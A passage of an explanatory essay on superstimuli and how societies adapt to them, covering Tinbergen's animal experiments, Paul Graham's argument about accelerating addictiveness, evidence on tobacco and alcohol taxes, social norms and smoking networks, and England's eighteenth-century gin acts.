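# How societies push back against engineered temptations: temperance, tobacco control, sugar taxes and the speed of AI

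## What does it mean for a society to adapt to an engineered temptation?

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural thing the response evolved for. The term comes from the study of animal behavior, and writers on health and technology now apply it to products such as sweetened drinks, pornography and video games. Societies usually respond to such products eventually. They develop manners around them, warn children about them, tax them, limit who may buy them and occasionally ban them. Counter-adaptation is the general name for the changes in custom, knowledge, law and technology by which a society reduces the harm a superstimulus does.

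### From gull chicks to soft drinks

A herring gull chick gets its food by pecking at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen offered chicks a series of models and compared how often they pecked. A thin red rod with white bands drew more pecks than an accurate three-dimensional model of a gull's head. The rod had more of the redness and contrast that chicks respond to, though it looked nothing like a gull. Tinbergen shared the Nobel Prize in medicine in 1973, and Karolinska Institutet (1973), which awards the prize, singled out his discovery that exaggerating certain features of the bill produces a more intense response than the real bill does. But in his first data on the color of the patch, chicks favored black over red, and he later adjusted those data. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues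 (2009) repeated and extended the color tests.

Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that innate behavior responds to only a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. A male stickleback attacks a crude dummy with a red underside and mostly ignores a lifelike one without the red. A robin attacks a tuft of red feathers but not a stuffed young robin with a brown breast. When a response depends on two or three features, any object with more of those features can trigger it, which is why a chick might prefer a stick to its parent.

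The exaggeration has to be of the right kind, though. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends placed about two hundred decorated fake eggs in a gull colony. The gulls cared little about color or dots and ignored square eggs, but went to great lengths to retrieve a big egg with rounded corners. Sometimes exaggeration fails outright. In the playback experiment in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, the calls of cuckoo chicks did not make barn swallows bring more food, and the males brought less. Anyone who wants to create a superstimulus therefore has to find the features that work by trial and error, as food companies do with taste panels.

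The psychologist Deirdre Barrett (2010), in *Supernormal Stimuli*, applied the idea to human products. She observed that animals mostly meet supernormal stimuli when an experimenter builds them, whereas people build their own. A sugary drink is probably her best example. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes the taste for sweetness as an if–then rule: if food tastes sweet, eat it now. The rule served people well when sweetness meant ripe fruit and food was scarce. A soft drink triggers the rule with more sugar than our ancestors could usually find, at any hour and for very little money. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, made the same argument about candy bars. He added that people can't taste how healthy a food is, so a manufacturer who perfects the taste has less incentive to perfect the nutrition.

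In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose eight times a day between two levers, one delivering saccharin-sweetened water and the other an intravenous dose of cocaine. Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred the sweet water. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold did not change this, nor did delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds. Even after three weeks of heavy cocaine use, rats switched to the sweet lever. Ordinary sugar worked as well as saccharin. The results suggest that the pull of sweetness can be strong, but they do not quite test the definition of a superstimulus, which requires comparing concentrated sweetness with natural sweetness, such as a soft drink with a piece of fruit. The researchers offered the link to human addiction as speculation.

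The analogy is loose in other ways too. Ethologists have since dropped much of the theory Tinbergen built around the concept, including the innate releasing mechanism, a dedicated nervous circuit for each instinctive reaction. People may overeat sugary food because their appetite controls fail to register it properly, rather than because extra sweetness attracts them more. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* argues that the mismatch between ancestral scarcity and modern plenty does not fully explain unhealthy eating. Soft drinks, unlike the banded rod shown to the chicks, are also marketed. *Food Addiction* lists large marketing campaigns, along with cheap ingredients, long shelf life and convenience, among the reasons people eat so much processed food.

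Cigarettes fit the concept of a supernormal stimulus worst. Nicotine acts directly on receptors in the brain, and it is hard to name the natural object that a cigarette exaggerates. Barrett stretches the concept further, to stuffed animals, television and atomic bombs, and a term that broad predicts little about any one of them. For tobacco and spirits, it is simpler and more useful to say that people took something they already liked and made it stronger.

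### Graham's argument

The programmer and investor Paul Graham starts from that idea in his short essay *The Acceleration of Addictiveness* (2010). Hard liquor, cigarettes, heroin and crack, he writes, are all concentrated forms of less addictive predecessors. In his view, the people who concentrated them were doing what engineers do everywhere, making things deliver more of what their users want. We call the result progress when we are glad to have the want, as with more efficient solar cells, and regret it when we would rather not have it, as when chemists turned opium into heroin. Since the same process produces both, faster technological progress means that things people like too much also arrive faster. Products people already use can become addictive too. Graham writes that he had avoided most addictions but became addicted to the internet because it became addictive while he was using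 it.

The writer Scott Berkun, in a reply also titled *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, objected that technology is only a kind of power, and that whether it counts as progress depends on how it is used. That is a fair point about the word "progress", but it doesn't refute Graham's forecast, which requires only better tools for concentrating things and someone with a reason to use them. Yudkowsky had already described the reason with an example, using made-up numbers, in which a company that makes its game 5% more addictive might take half of a competitor's customers. The incentive is real enough, and it continues even after the product begins to harm the buyer.

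More hopefully, Graham argues that societies eventually develop "antibodies" to addictive new things, as he saw happen with cigarettes. Smoking first spread like a disease through a population with no previous exposure, until even his non-smoking parents kept ashtrays for guests. Then people learned of the dangers, customs changed, and within about twenty years smoking went from something movie stars did in publicity shots to a rather seedy habit. He grants that laws contributed a lot to this change, but he thinks legislators could not have passed them if customs had not changed first.

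All this took "on the order of 100 years", and the essay is pessimistic about what happens if new addictions arrive faster than customs can form. People could then no longer rely on custom for protection. They would have to work out for themselves what to avoid, and they would look eccentric for doing so, because what most people do would increasingly differ from what is good for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) raises a related worry about culture shaped by AI.

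Graham gives no formula, but his argument compares how quickly new products arrive with how quickly societies adapt to them. The response lag, *L*, is the time from a product's mass adoption to a large, sustained fall in its use or harm. If *r* new products of this kind reach mass adoption each year, then in the long run a society lacks an effective defense against about *r* × *L* of them at any time. With a lag of 100 years, that means two products if one arrives every 50 years, and twenty if one arrives every five years. Shortening the lag would reduce this number. So would a class-wide defense, a norm or rule that covers a whole kind of product, including versions not yet invented, because one response would then cover several new products.

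Graham considered the second possibility and disliked it. He suspected that the revival of evangelical Christianity in the United States was partly a reaction to drugs, and that it gave frightened parents a whole set of customs at once. He thought adopting the whole set led people to reject science as well as drugs. He presents this as a guess, but the problem he describes applies to any broad norm, which will rule out some harmless or useful things too.

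He was also skeptical of prohibition. In a note he says that governments could restrict technological progress to the desirable kind only to a limited degree without becoming police states, and that "bans often do more harm than good". His two examples, given without figures, are Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, and the later campaign against illegal drugs. Readers who commented under Yudkowsky's essay disagreed on this point. One held that drug bans had not helped society and that early education works better. Another held that bans plainly reduce the number of users even when they are far from fully effective. They could both be right, because a ban can reduce the number of users and still increase the total harm.

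Graham's essay is best read as a clearly structured hypothesis. It rests on a single case, told largely from memory, and treats the acceleration of technology as beyond doubt. Graham does not say when his hundred years begin or end, and the figure depends heavily on both dates. The hypothesis would be wrong if social responses sped up along with the products, or if laws led customs instead of following them.

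### Where the antibody metaphor fits

The antibody metaphor fits in several ways. Antibodies form after exposure, and societies have mostly responded to a product only once its damage was visible. Graham calls the early victims canaries in the coal mine, whose sad example teaches later generations. A body also responds faster to a pathogen it has met before. Finally, antibodies are specific, as is much of what societies learn. Someone who would never light a cigarette in a friend's kitchen may vape there without hesitation, because the rule he learned was about smoke.

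The immune system analogy fits politics badly because a society has no single system that identifies an invader and mobilizes against it. Parents, doctors, churches, legislatures, courts and insurers each have different powers and reasons to act, and nobody is in charge of them all. One consequence, Yudkowsky noted, is that regulators put little effort into preventing low-grade harm from a product that millions enjoy, because their careers depend on preventing failures spectacular enough to make the newspapers.

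People also disagree about whether there is anything to fight. Most drinkers do not regard themselves as ill, and Graham himself would rather live in a world with wine than without it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay summarized the economists' view that people who find candy too tempting can choose workplaces without candy machines, and that a case for stricter rules needs evidence that people underestimate their own lack of self-control. Others would reply that children choose neither their schools nor the shops on the way there. The Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010) reports a broader version of this reply, that a laboratory animal that escapes will go back to natural stimuli, while people live in an artificial world they made and have nowhere comparable to escape to. Barrett places most of her hope in self-control, but for this reason she also recommended new government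 regulation.

Finally, producers resist deliberately, whereas viruses mutate blindly. A company can read a draft law, hire lobbyists, fund research, and change the recipe before the law takes effect. It also employs voters and pays taxes. Infection has no equivalent to a treasury that collects revenue from a product and so has some interest in people continuing to buy it.

### The kinds of defense

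Counter-adaptation takes at least seven forms, and most countries use several at once.

- Custom and stigma work through other people's reactions. Smokers who step outside the office door to light up are often following a social norm, a shared rule of conduct that people keep partly because they expect others to keep it and to disapprove of those who do not.
- Information changes what buyers know. The US government's nutrition guidelines for 2025–2030 recommend limiting highly processed food, as *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* points out.
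- Governments raise the price, usually with an excise tax, a tax on one particular good. The United Kingdom charges such a levy on sugary soft drinks.
- Limits on availability make a product harder to get without forbidding it. In Sweden, shoppers can buy spirits to take home only from a state-owned chain of stores.
- Product rules apply to the thing itself. The European Union does not allow manufacturers to sell menthol cigarettes.
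- Lawsuits can make producers pay for past harm and change their conduct. In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to make annual payments and to accept limits on their marketing.
- Medical treatment helps people who already have the habit, for instance with nicotine patches that ease withdrawal.

The list runs roughly from defenses that nobody has to enact to those that need an institution with money and legal powers. Graham's essay is almost entirely about the first two. If price or product rules can work before customs change, his hundred years may be how long one slow route takes rather than a general limit on how fast societies can adapt.

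### Use, harm and attitude

A defense can succeed in three different senses, and people who argue about whether a policy "worked" often have different ones in mind.

Use is the easiest to count. Researchers measure it as prevalence, the share of a population that has a habit at a given time, or as the amount consumed per person. If light drinkers give up alcohol and heavy drinkers carry on, prevalence can drop a lot while consumption per person hardly changes.

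Harm means the deaths, illness, debt, violence or lost time that follow from use. Total harm is roughly the number of users, times the amount each consumes, times the harm per unit. A policy can change any of these three factors, and sometimes lowers one while raising another. If a ban halves total use but leaves the remaining users with an illegal supply that is three times as dangerous, total harm rises by half. Conversely, stricter enforcement against drunk driving can save lives even if people drink as much as before. Changes in harm can also lag behind changes in use. Lung cancer appears decades after a smoker's first cigarette, so deaths can keep rising long after smoking has begun to fall.

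Attitude is what people think of the habit and of those who have it. One change in attitude is denormalization, in which a habit once taken for granted comes to be seen as unusual or disreputable. Denormalization may outlast the law that encouraged it, but it can also make life worse for people who cannot stop, by adding stigma to their disease. A change in attitude also does not guarantee a change in behavior. By 2010 most of the people Graham knew thought they had a problem with the internet, and he himself refused to buy an iPhone and took up long hikes to get away from it. His circle's attitudes had changed within about fifteen years of the internet's mass adoption, but their use of it had not obviously fallen.

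## How do norms, prices and rules change what people consume?

Graham's friends came to dislike their internet habit but kept it. A higher price can reduce use even among people whose opinion of the product has not changed.

### What a higher price does

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by one percent. According to the Tax Foundation, an American tax policy think tank, policymakers and the World Health Organization commonly use an elasticity for cigarettes of -0.4 in rich countries and -0.8 in poorer ones, which means that a one percent price rise reduces purchases by 0.4 percent in rich countries and 0.8 percent in poorer ones.

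Suppose a new tax raises the price of a pack from $8 to $10, an increase of 25 percent. With an elasticity of −0.4, purchases fall by about 10 percent (25 × −0.4 = −10), so smokers who used to buy 100 packs now buy about 90. (Simple multiplication slightly overstates the effect of large price changes. If the elasticity stays at −0.4 throughout the increase, they buy 100 × 1.25^−0.4, or about 91.5 packs.) Smokers' total spending rises from $800 to about $900. Spending usually rises with price when the elasticity is between 0 and −1, which helps explain why treasuries favor tobacco taxes.

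A 25 percent rise in a tax raises the price by much less than 25 percent. Doubling a tax that makes up a fifth of the price raises the price by a fifth, assuming sellers pass on exactly the tax. Inflation also reduces the real value of most excise taxes unless legislators raise them, because they are fixed sums per bottle or pack. In the United States the real price of spirits fell by 32 percent between 1975 and 1990, as Chaloupka, Grossman and Saffer (2002) report in *The Effects of Price on Alcohol Consumption and Alcohol-Related Problems*. Even after Congress raised the federal tax on spirits in 1991, the tax would have needed to be about four times higher to regain its 1951 real value.

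People take time to respond fully to a price change when a product is addictive. *Tobacco Taxes and Public Policy to Discourage Smoking* estimates that the price elasticity for cigarettes is between −0.30 and −0.50 at first, meaning a 10% price rise cuts consumption by 3% to 5%, and 1.75 times as large in the long run. Someone who smokes less this year has a weaker habit next year, so the effect of a single price rise grows over time.

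In *The impacts of alcohol taxes*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2015) settles on a price elasticity of −0.5 as a rule of thumb for alcohol. He summarizes one large survey of the research that found average elasticities of −0.46 for beer, −0.69 for wine and −0.80 for spirits, but only −0.51 for alcohol as a whole, probably because drinkers can switch to beer when whisky gets more expensive. These averages may somewhat overstate the response to price, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Nelson (2013) corrected for this and for outliers in *Meta-analysis of alcohol price and income elasticities*, and got figures for individual drinks that were 28 to 29 percent smaller than the usual ones.

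### Do the heaviest users respond?

An average elasticity could be misleading, because a tax that led only light drinkers to cut back would reduce sales but barely reduce harm. Surveys are a poor way to check whether heavy drinkers cut back too, since they rely on those drinkers to report their own drinking.

Cook and Tauchen (1982), in *The Effect of Liquor Taxes on Heavy Drinking*, counted deaths from liver cirrhosis, most of which follow years of heavy drinking. They used annual figures from 30 American states over 16 years. The states changed their spirits taxes at different times, so they could check whether deaths fell in a state just after its tax went up, while allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. A tax increase of one dollar per proof gallon, in 1967 prices, reduced the cirrhosis death rate by 5.4 percent in the short run and by perhaps twice that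 in the long run. The death rate can respond within a year or two, even though the disease takes decades to develop, because at any time some people are so ill that a little more or less drinking decides whether they survive the year.

Roodman rebuilt the analysis with his own data and got a similar answer. When he extended the period to 1960–2004, the effect roughly doubled. Spirits taxes had no detectable effect on deaths unrelated to alcohol, as one would expect if the taxes prevent deaths by reducing drinking. From this and sudden tax changes elsewhere, he estimates that a 10 percent rise in the price of alcohol cuts deaths from alcohol-caused diseases by 9 to 25 percent. Michael Grossman, one of Chaloupka's coauthors, had earlier estimated that the same rise would cut cirrhosis deaths by 8.3 to 12.8 percent once heavy drinkers had fully adjusted. Chaloupka and colleagues also describe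 a study covering 1982 to 1988 that found no significant effect of price on such deaths, which they call surprising.

Studies of drinking itself are less encouraging. Xuan, Babor and colleagues (2016) report in *Comment on "binge drinking and alcohol prices"* that ten studies of heavy drinking give an average price elasticity of −0.28, about half the figure for drinking in general. *Perspectives on Alcohol Taxation* gives an estimate in which moderate drinkers respond strongly to price, with an elasticity of −1.19, while the very heaviest drinkers show no clear response.

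Illinois raised its taxes on spirits and wine sharply in 2009, mainly because of a budget shortfall caused by the recession. *The Effects of Alcohol Excise Tax Increases by Drinking Level* (Saffer, Gehrsitz and Grossman, 2022) followed 22,262 households in 44 states that recorded their shopping with scanners at home. It grouped households by what they bought in the year before the tax, and compared Illinois with a weighted mix of other states that had matched it until then. The heaviest-buying tenth of drinking households cut their purchases of pure alcohol by about 5.5 percent and the rest by about 4.8 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This contradicts the alcohol industry's claim that such taxes don't reduce heavy drinking, but only 90 of the heavy-drinking households were in Illinois. An earlier study of store sales by the same researchers found that extra beer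 purchases offset much of the fall in wine and spirits, and in some estimates all of it.

Since May 2018, shops in Scotland have had to charge a minimum price per unit of alcohol, initially 50 pence. Evaluations cited in *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* suggest that sales fell by 3.0 to 3.5 percent and deaths wholly caused by alcohol by 13.4 percent. Yet *The impact of Scotland's minimum unit pricing for alcohol policy*, which drew on interviews with 706 people receiving treatment for their drinking in Scotland and northern England, found no significant change in how much the Scottish patients drank. The share of those patients whose alcohol cost under 50 pence a unit dropped from 60.6 to 6.3 percent, so many of them were paying more. Deaths would hardly have fallen so much further than sales unless some people at high risk had cut down. Heavy drinkers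 as a group therefore generally respond to price, but some of those who are already severely dependent do not.

### Rules as part of the price

Rules can work much like taxes. In economics, the full price of a drink includes the money paid, the time spent getting it and the risk of a penalty. Minimum drinking ages, earlier shop closing times and tougher drunk-driving laws raise the full price without changing the shelf price.

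Chaloupka and colleagues describe a study that used surveys of American high school seniors to estimate the effect of raising the federal beer tax enough to offset inflation since 1951. In 1982, the increase would have reduced a student's probability of binge drinking by 18.4 percent. By 1989, when every state had a drinking age of 21, the same increase would have reduced it by only 6.5 percent. This is probably because getting fake identification and finding a willing seller had become a larger part of the burden of buying alcohol, so the same tax added proportionally less to it. Adding the effect of a tax measured in one place to the effect of an age limit measured in another therefore can't predict what both would do together.

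### Why a habit outlasts its popularity

Disapproval also deters people, but how much depends on how many others disapprove. This makes a norm a coordination problem, in which the best thing for each person to do depends on what everyone else does. A host who dislikes smoke puts out an ashtray because guests expect one, and the guests light up because they see an ashtray. Most people in the room might prefer a different rule, but whoever acts on it first looks rude. In the mid-1960s, ashtrays were still everywhere even though only about 45 percent of American adults smoked. There were already enough non-smokers to change the custom, but they did not expect one another to object until much later.

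*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how many determined dissenters it takes to overturn a custom. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Each pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, varying their share of the group from about 15 to 30 percent.

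In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter, an average of 6 percent of the other members used the new name at the end. In the five groups at or above a quarter, between 72 and 100 percent did. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate was enough to get most of the other members to adopt the new name.

A quarter of the group can be enough because people base their expectations on recent encounters. In the researchers' model, each person remembers roughly the last dozen encounters and chooses the name that worked best in them. If 25 percent of the group always uses the new name and everyone else uses the old one, a person has about a 1.4 percent chance of meeting the new name in at least seven of twelve rounds. With 15 percent, the chance is under 0.1 percent. Each person who switches by chance makes the next switch a little more likely, and past a certain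 point people switch to the new name faster than they switch back.

The experiment is clean partly because participants had no craving for the old name and nobody advertised it. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal figure. In their model, the minority must be larger when people have longer memories. They also calculate that a moderate bias toward the old custom raises the threshold only slightly, but they did not test this on people. For tobacco, the study supports the idea that a norm can look stable until shortly before it collapses, but it is much weaker evidence of how many objectors that takes.

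### Does quitting spread?

Christakis and Fowler (2008), in *The Collective Dynamics of Smoking in a Large Social Network*, looked for a similar process outside the laboratory. They reconstructed a network of 12,067 people, covering 1971 to 2003, from the Framingham Heart Study, a medical study in Massachusetts whose records included participants' relatives, friends and coworkers.

Smokers clustered together in a social network studied over three decades. A smoker's direct contacts were 61 percent more likely to smoke than if smoking had been distributed at random, contacts of contacts were 29 percent more likely, and people one step further out were 11 percent more likely. Smoking fell steeply over the period, yet the remaining clusters of smokers stayed about the same size. The clusters would have shrunk if people had quit one by one, so whole groups seem to have stopped at around the same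 time. Those who went on smoking moved to the edge of the network.

Christakis and Fowler then estimated how a person's chance of smoking changed when someone close to them quit.

| Who quit | Fall in the person's chance of smoking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 67% | 59 to 73 |
| Friend the person had named | 36% | 12 to 55 |
| Coworker in a small firm | 34% | 5 to 56 |
| Sibling | 25% | 14 to 35 |
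| Someone who named the person as a friend, but whom the person did not name | 15% | −35 to 50 |

Whether immediate neighbors smoked made no difference. Friends also did not seem to influence heavy smoking (a pack a day or more) the way they influenced lighter smoking.

Similar people tend to become friends, which sociologists call homophily, so friends might quit smoking at the same time without influencing one another. A group of cautious friends, for example, might all quit after reading the same news story. Christakis and Fowler tried to address this by controlling for whether each person and each contact had smoked at the previous examination. They also pointed to the direction of friendship, arguing that if a shared trait explained everything, it should not matter who had named whom as a friend.

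Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that such adjustments can't solve the problem in general. If some unrecorded trait affects both whom people befriend and how they behave, then a friend's past behavior carries information about that trait and so helps predict a person's later behavior, even when neither influences the other. They also simulated a network with no influence, and it still showed the difference between the two directions of friendship that was supposed to be evidence of influence. That difference was weak in the smoking data, as the overlapping intervals in the table show. *Controversy over social contagion* (2010) recounts how other critics applied the same kind of analysis to acne, headaches and height, which also appeared contagious.

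Which explanation is right matters for policy. A tax or clinic that persuades one smoker to stop will also lead some of that smoker's friends to quit, at no extra cost, if quitting spreads, but not if friends are merely alike. Evidence from interventions is thin. *Efficacy of a smoking cessation program in a population of adolescent smokers* reports on a trial of a quitting program in vocational schools. Among smokers who had not joined the program, 25.4 percent stopped if at least two classmates had joined, compared with 15.2 percent in other classes. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and classes with more volunteers may already have been keener to quit. Spouses and close friends very plausibly have some influence on each other's smoking, but the exact percentages deserve little trust.

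### Everyone a little, or a few people a lot

Taxes and norms affect everyone, including people in no danger. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave the classic defense of this approach in a 1985 paper, *Sick individuals and sick populations*. He argued that risk factors usually follow something like a bell curve, and that shifting the whole curve can prevent more disease than treating the people at its high-risk end. The reason, according to *Combating Disease Mongering*, is that a large number of people at low risk may produce more cases than a small number at high risk.

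If 9,000 people have a 1 percent risk of a disease and another 1,000 have a 5 percent risk, the first group will have 90 cases and the second 50. A clinic that halves the high-risk group's risk prevents 25 cases. A measure that cuts everyone's risk by a fifth prevents 28, without anyone having to identify the high-risk people first.

Lowering average consumption can also reduce the share of people who consume dangerous amounts. If consumption follows a bell curve and becomes dangerous at two standard deviations above the average, about 2.3 percent of people are above that level. If everyone consumed a fifth of a standard deviation less, the share would fall to 1.4 percent, a drop of nearly 40 percent. Rose found a similar pattern for alcohol. *Public mental health from an international perspective* describes an international study in which average drinking closely tracked the prevalence of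 problem drinking, and a difference of only 15 milliliters a week in the average was associated with a considerable difference in problem drinking.

The argument depends on the numbers, though. If the 1,000 high-risk people in the example had a 30 percent risk, the clinic would prevent 150 cases and the general measure only 78. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* also notes that targeting a high-risk group can be more efficient when that group produces many of the cases. Alcohol is a mixed case. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* cites it as a textbook example of a burden that comes mostly from moderate users, but cirrhosis comes mainly from heavy ones, and in Saffer and colleagues' shopping data about 7 percent of the population bought half the alcohol. The evidence that many heavy drinkers respond to an alcohol tax supports it better than Rose's arithmetic alone.

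Rose knew that his approach had a political weakness, which he called the prevention paradox. A measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* adds that public support may be weak as a result, and that money and attention tend to go to helping identifiable people at high risk.

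### Is it right to make people pay?

Many economists would say that improving people's health is not enough to justify a tax. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy gave the main theoretical reason in 1988. In their model of rational addiction, consuming something today makes a person want more of it tomorrow, and the person takes this into account, so someone who starts smoking has judged that the pleasure is worth the later illness and dependence. A government may still tax smokers for harm they do to others, but on this view a tax meant to protect smokers from themselves does not make them better off.

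The theory predicts that people who look ahead will cut down this year if they expect the price to rise next year, since a strong habit will then cost more to maintain. Chaloupka and colleagues report a study of drinkers aged 17 to 29 in which current drinking depended on future as well as past drinking, which suggests that young drinkers think ahead to some extent. The long-run price elasticity was −0.65, more than double the −0.29 from a model without addiction.

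In a rival model from 2001, the economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi kept Becker and Murphy's forward-looking addicts but assumed that they give extra weight to the present, so they can fail to follow their own plans. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 10 units of pleasure now and 15 units of harm later, and that she counts anything in the future at 60 percent of its value. When she plans for tomorrow, she discounts both the pleasure and the harm, compares 6 with 9, and decides not to smoke. When tomorrow comes, the pleasure is immediate, so she compares 10 with 9 and smokes. A tax that reduces the immediate pleasure by the equivalent of 2 units changes the second comparison to 8 against 9, so she doesn't smoke, as she had planned.

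This smoker would also cut down before an announced price rise, so evidence of foresight doesn't help us choose between the two models. Smokers' own accounts of their habit are more helpful. More than two-thirds of American smokers say they want to quit, and most who succeed need several attempts, according to *Some Economics of Tobacco Regulation* (2022). That looks more like a failure of self-control than a settled choice. A defender of Becker and Murphy could answer that "I want to quit" may only mean "I wish quitting were painless", but repeated failed attempts are hard to explain if smokers foresee their own behavior accurately.

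The self-control model also provides the best reply to the charge of paternalism, that officials are substituting their judgment for the buyer's. The tax helps a smoker who wants to quit act on her own judgment, and she can still buy cigarettes if she changes her mind. But this reply doesn't justify taxing contented smokers, who pay the same tax for help they don't want. It is weaker still for alcohol, because most drinkers harm neither themselves nor anyone else. The case for taxing them has to rest on drunk driving, violence and other harm to other people, and on whether the cost to moderate drinkers is small enough to accept.

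Opponents also object that these taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from the poor. This is true, and *Tobacco Taxes and Public Policy to Discourage Smoking* shows that cigarette taxes became more regressive as smoking fell sharply in the highest income groups. In Illinois, most households avoided paying more per ounce of alcohol by switching to cheaper products. Only low-income drinkers, who were already buying cheap products, paid more per ounce, by 5 to 6 percent.

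The usual reply is that poorer people also gain the most. The ITC Project's *ITC Tobacco Price and Taxation* (2014), a report from an international survey of tobacco users, says that poorer smokers in Bangladesh responded most to price, although the evidence from other poor countries is mixed. In Scotland the death rate from alcohol is over five times higher in the most deprived areas than in the least, as *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations* notes, and a gap remains after allowing for how much people drink. So a given reduction in drinking probably saves more lives in the most deprived areas. This is a good answer for people who cut down, but those who can't are left with the same illness and less money. The fair thing would be to spend some of the revenue on treating them.

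### How law and custom feed each other

Graham thought that legislators could act against smoking only after customs had changed. A similar link between customs and laws makes the effects of alcohol taxes hard to measure. As Chaloupka and colleagues explain, people in a state where many disapprove of drinking may both drink less and vote for higher taxes, and a careless researcher will then attribute the effect of disapproval to the tax. The bias can also run the other way, because a state where many people drink may tax alcohol for the large revenue it raises.

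Researchers try to separate the effect of taxes from that of local custom by comparing each state only with itself, before and after a tax change. When the economist Thomas Dee did this for high school seniors, the effect of beer taxes on drinking disappeared. In another study, of young adults, the same correction only reduced the long-run elasticity from −0.65 to −0.54, and in a third the effect grew. Custom evidently explains some of the apparent effect of taxes, but researchers disagree about how much.

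Laws change customs as well. *The High-benefit Approach* lists new norms that make the healthy choice easier among the advantages of population-wide measures. The naming experiment suggests why. A well-publicized law, such as a ban on smoking in restaurants, changes everyone's expectations on the same day, while a dissenting minority has to change them one encounter at a time. Diners who would never have complained about a stranger's cigarette can now cite the ban.

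This works only if people believe that others will comply. Suppose the authorities in a city of 100,000 can pursue 1,000 offenders a year. If 2,000 people break a rule, each has a 50 percent chance of punishment. If 50,000 break it, the chance is 2 percent, and the penalty would have to be 25 times harsher to deter people equally. Judges and juries are unlikely to impose a harsh penalty for something they do themselves, and neighbors who share the habit don't report it. A law slightly stricter than custom can therefore change custom, but a much stricter one may go largely unenforced, as American Prohibition did in many cities. After Prohibition ended, the states turned to controls and taxes meant to encourage moderation, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Raising Excise Taxes Can Help Fight Alcohol Abuse*.

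The American drinking age of 21 is a milder case of a law stricter than the norms of the people it governed. Dee found that heavy drinking among high school seniors fell by 8.4 percent when a state raised its drinking age from 18. Students reported their own drinking, and Roodman suspects that the law partly changed their answers rather than their behavior. But raising the age also reduced traffic deaths, and the reduction was more than twice as large at night as during the day. Far more crashes involve alcohol at night, so at least some students must have been drinking less.

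## Did the campaigns against spirits reduce drinking?

*Can legislation prevent debauchery?* (Warner, Her and colleagues, 2001) describes England's gin acts of 1729 to 1751 as a government's first systematic attempt to control the sale of alcohol. Since then governments and reformers have tried heavy taxes, licenses, public pledges, total bans, rationing and state-owned shops. Drinking often fell afterwards, but it is harder to say why, because a war, a bad harvest or an economic depression usually came at about the same time.

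### The English gin acts

Government policy helped create the gin boom. After William of Orange took the throne in 1688, Parliament restricted imports of French brandy and encouraged distilling at home. It ended the London distillers' monopoly in 1690 and kept duties on spirits low while raising those on beer. Alehouse keepers needed a license, but gin sellers did not. In 1726 a committee of magistrates concluded that London had at least 6,000 sellers of spirits. In the poorer districts one house in four or five was a dram shop, according to History Today's *End of the Gin Craze*, and other people sold gin from wheelbarrows and cellars.

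Parliament passed five major acts to control the trade. The table gives the terms and aftermath of four of them, mostly from Wigan Local History's *The Gin Acts, 1729-51*.

| Act | Annual license for sellers | Duty on spirits | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1729 | £20 | 5 shillings a gallon | Parliament repealed it in 1733; home production rose from 3.8 million gallons in 1730 to 6.4 million in 1735 |
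| 1736 | £50 | 20 shillings a gallon | A brief dip, then record production of about 8 million gallons by 1743 |
| 1743 | £1 | Much lower | More than 17,000 gin shops reported in London in 1749 |
| 1751 | £2 | Moderately higher | Consumption was 8.5 million gallons in 1751, 5.9 million a year later and 2.1 million in 1760 |

The 1729 act had wide exemptions. HeinOnline's *The Sad, Drunken Saga of the 18th Century Gin Craze* (2023) describes how distillers soon got around it with a drink nicknamed "Parliament Brandy". Landowners who sold grain to the distilleries then pressed Parliament to repeal the act.

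The 1736 act was meant to end the gin trade by making it too expensive. It required a £50 license, about £9,000 in today's money, which reportedly only two sellers ever bought. A woman selling drams from a barrow could not pay, so she had to give up her living or break the law. Enforcement depended on informers, who earned £5 for reporting an illegal shop, and crowds attacked them. London rioted in 1737. The government ordered magistrates to act, and prosecutions rose sharply in 1738, but the magistrates lost interest once the streets were quiet. Robert Walpole's ministry had accepted the bill reluctantly because it worried about losing tax revenue, and it cared more about open defiance than about drinking. Some illegal distillers made their gin with turpentine or sulfuric acid. In 1743 Parliament lowered both the duty and the license fee because it needed money for a war.

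The 1751 act was more modest and better designed. The government consulted the distillers while drafting it, and allowed only people who paid rent and local taxes to sell spirits. The license fee rose to £2, double the fee of 1743 (though some histories say the act lowered it), but still a small fraction of the fee of 1736. A respectable shopkeeper could afford that, and once licensed, probably had a reason to want unlicensed rivals shut down.

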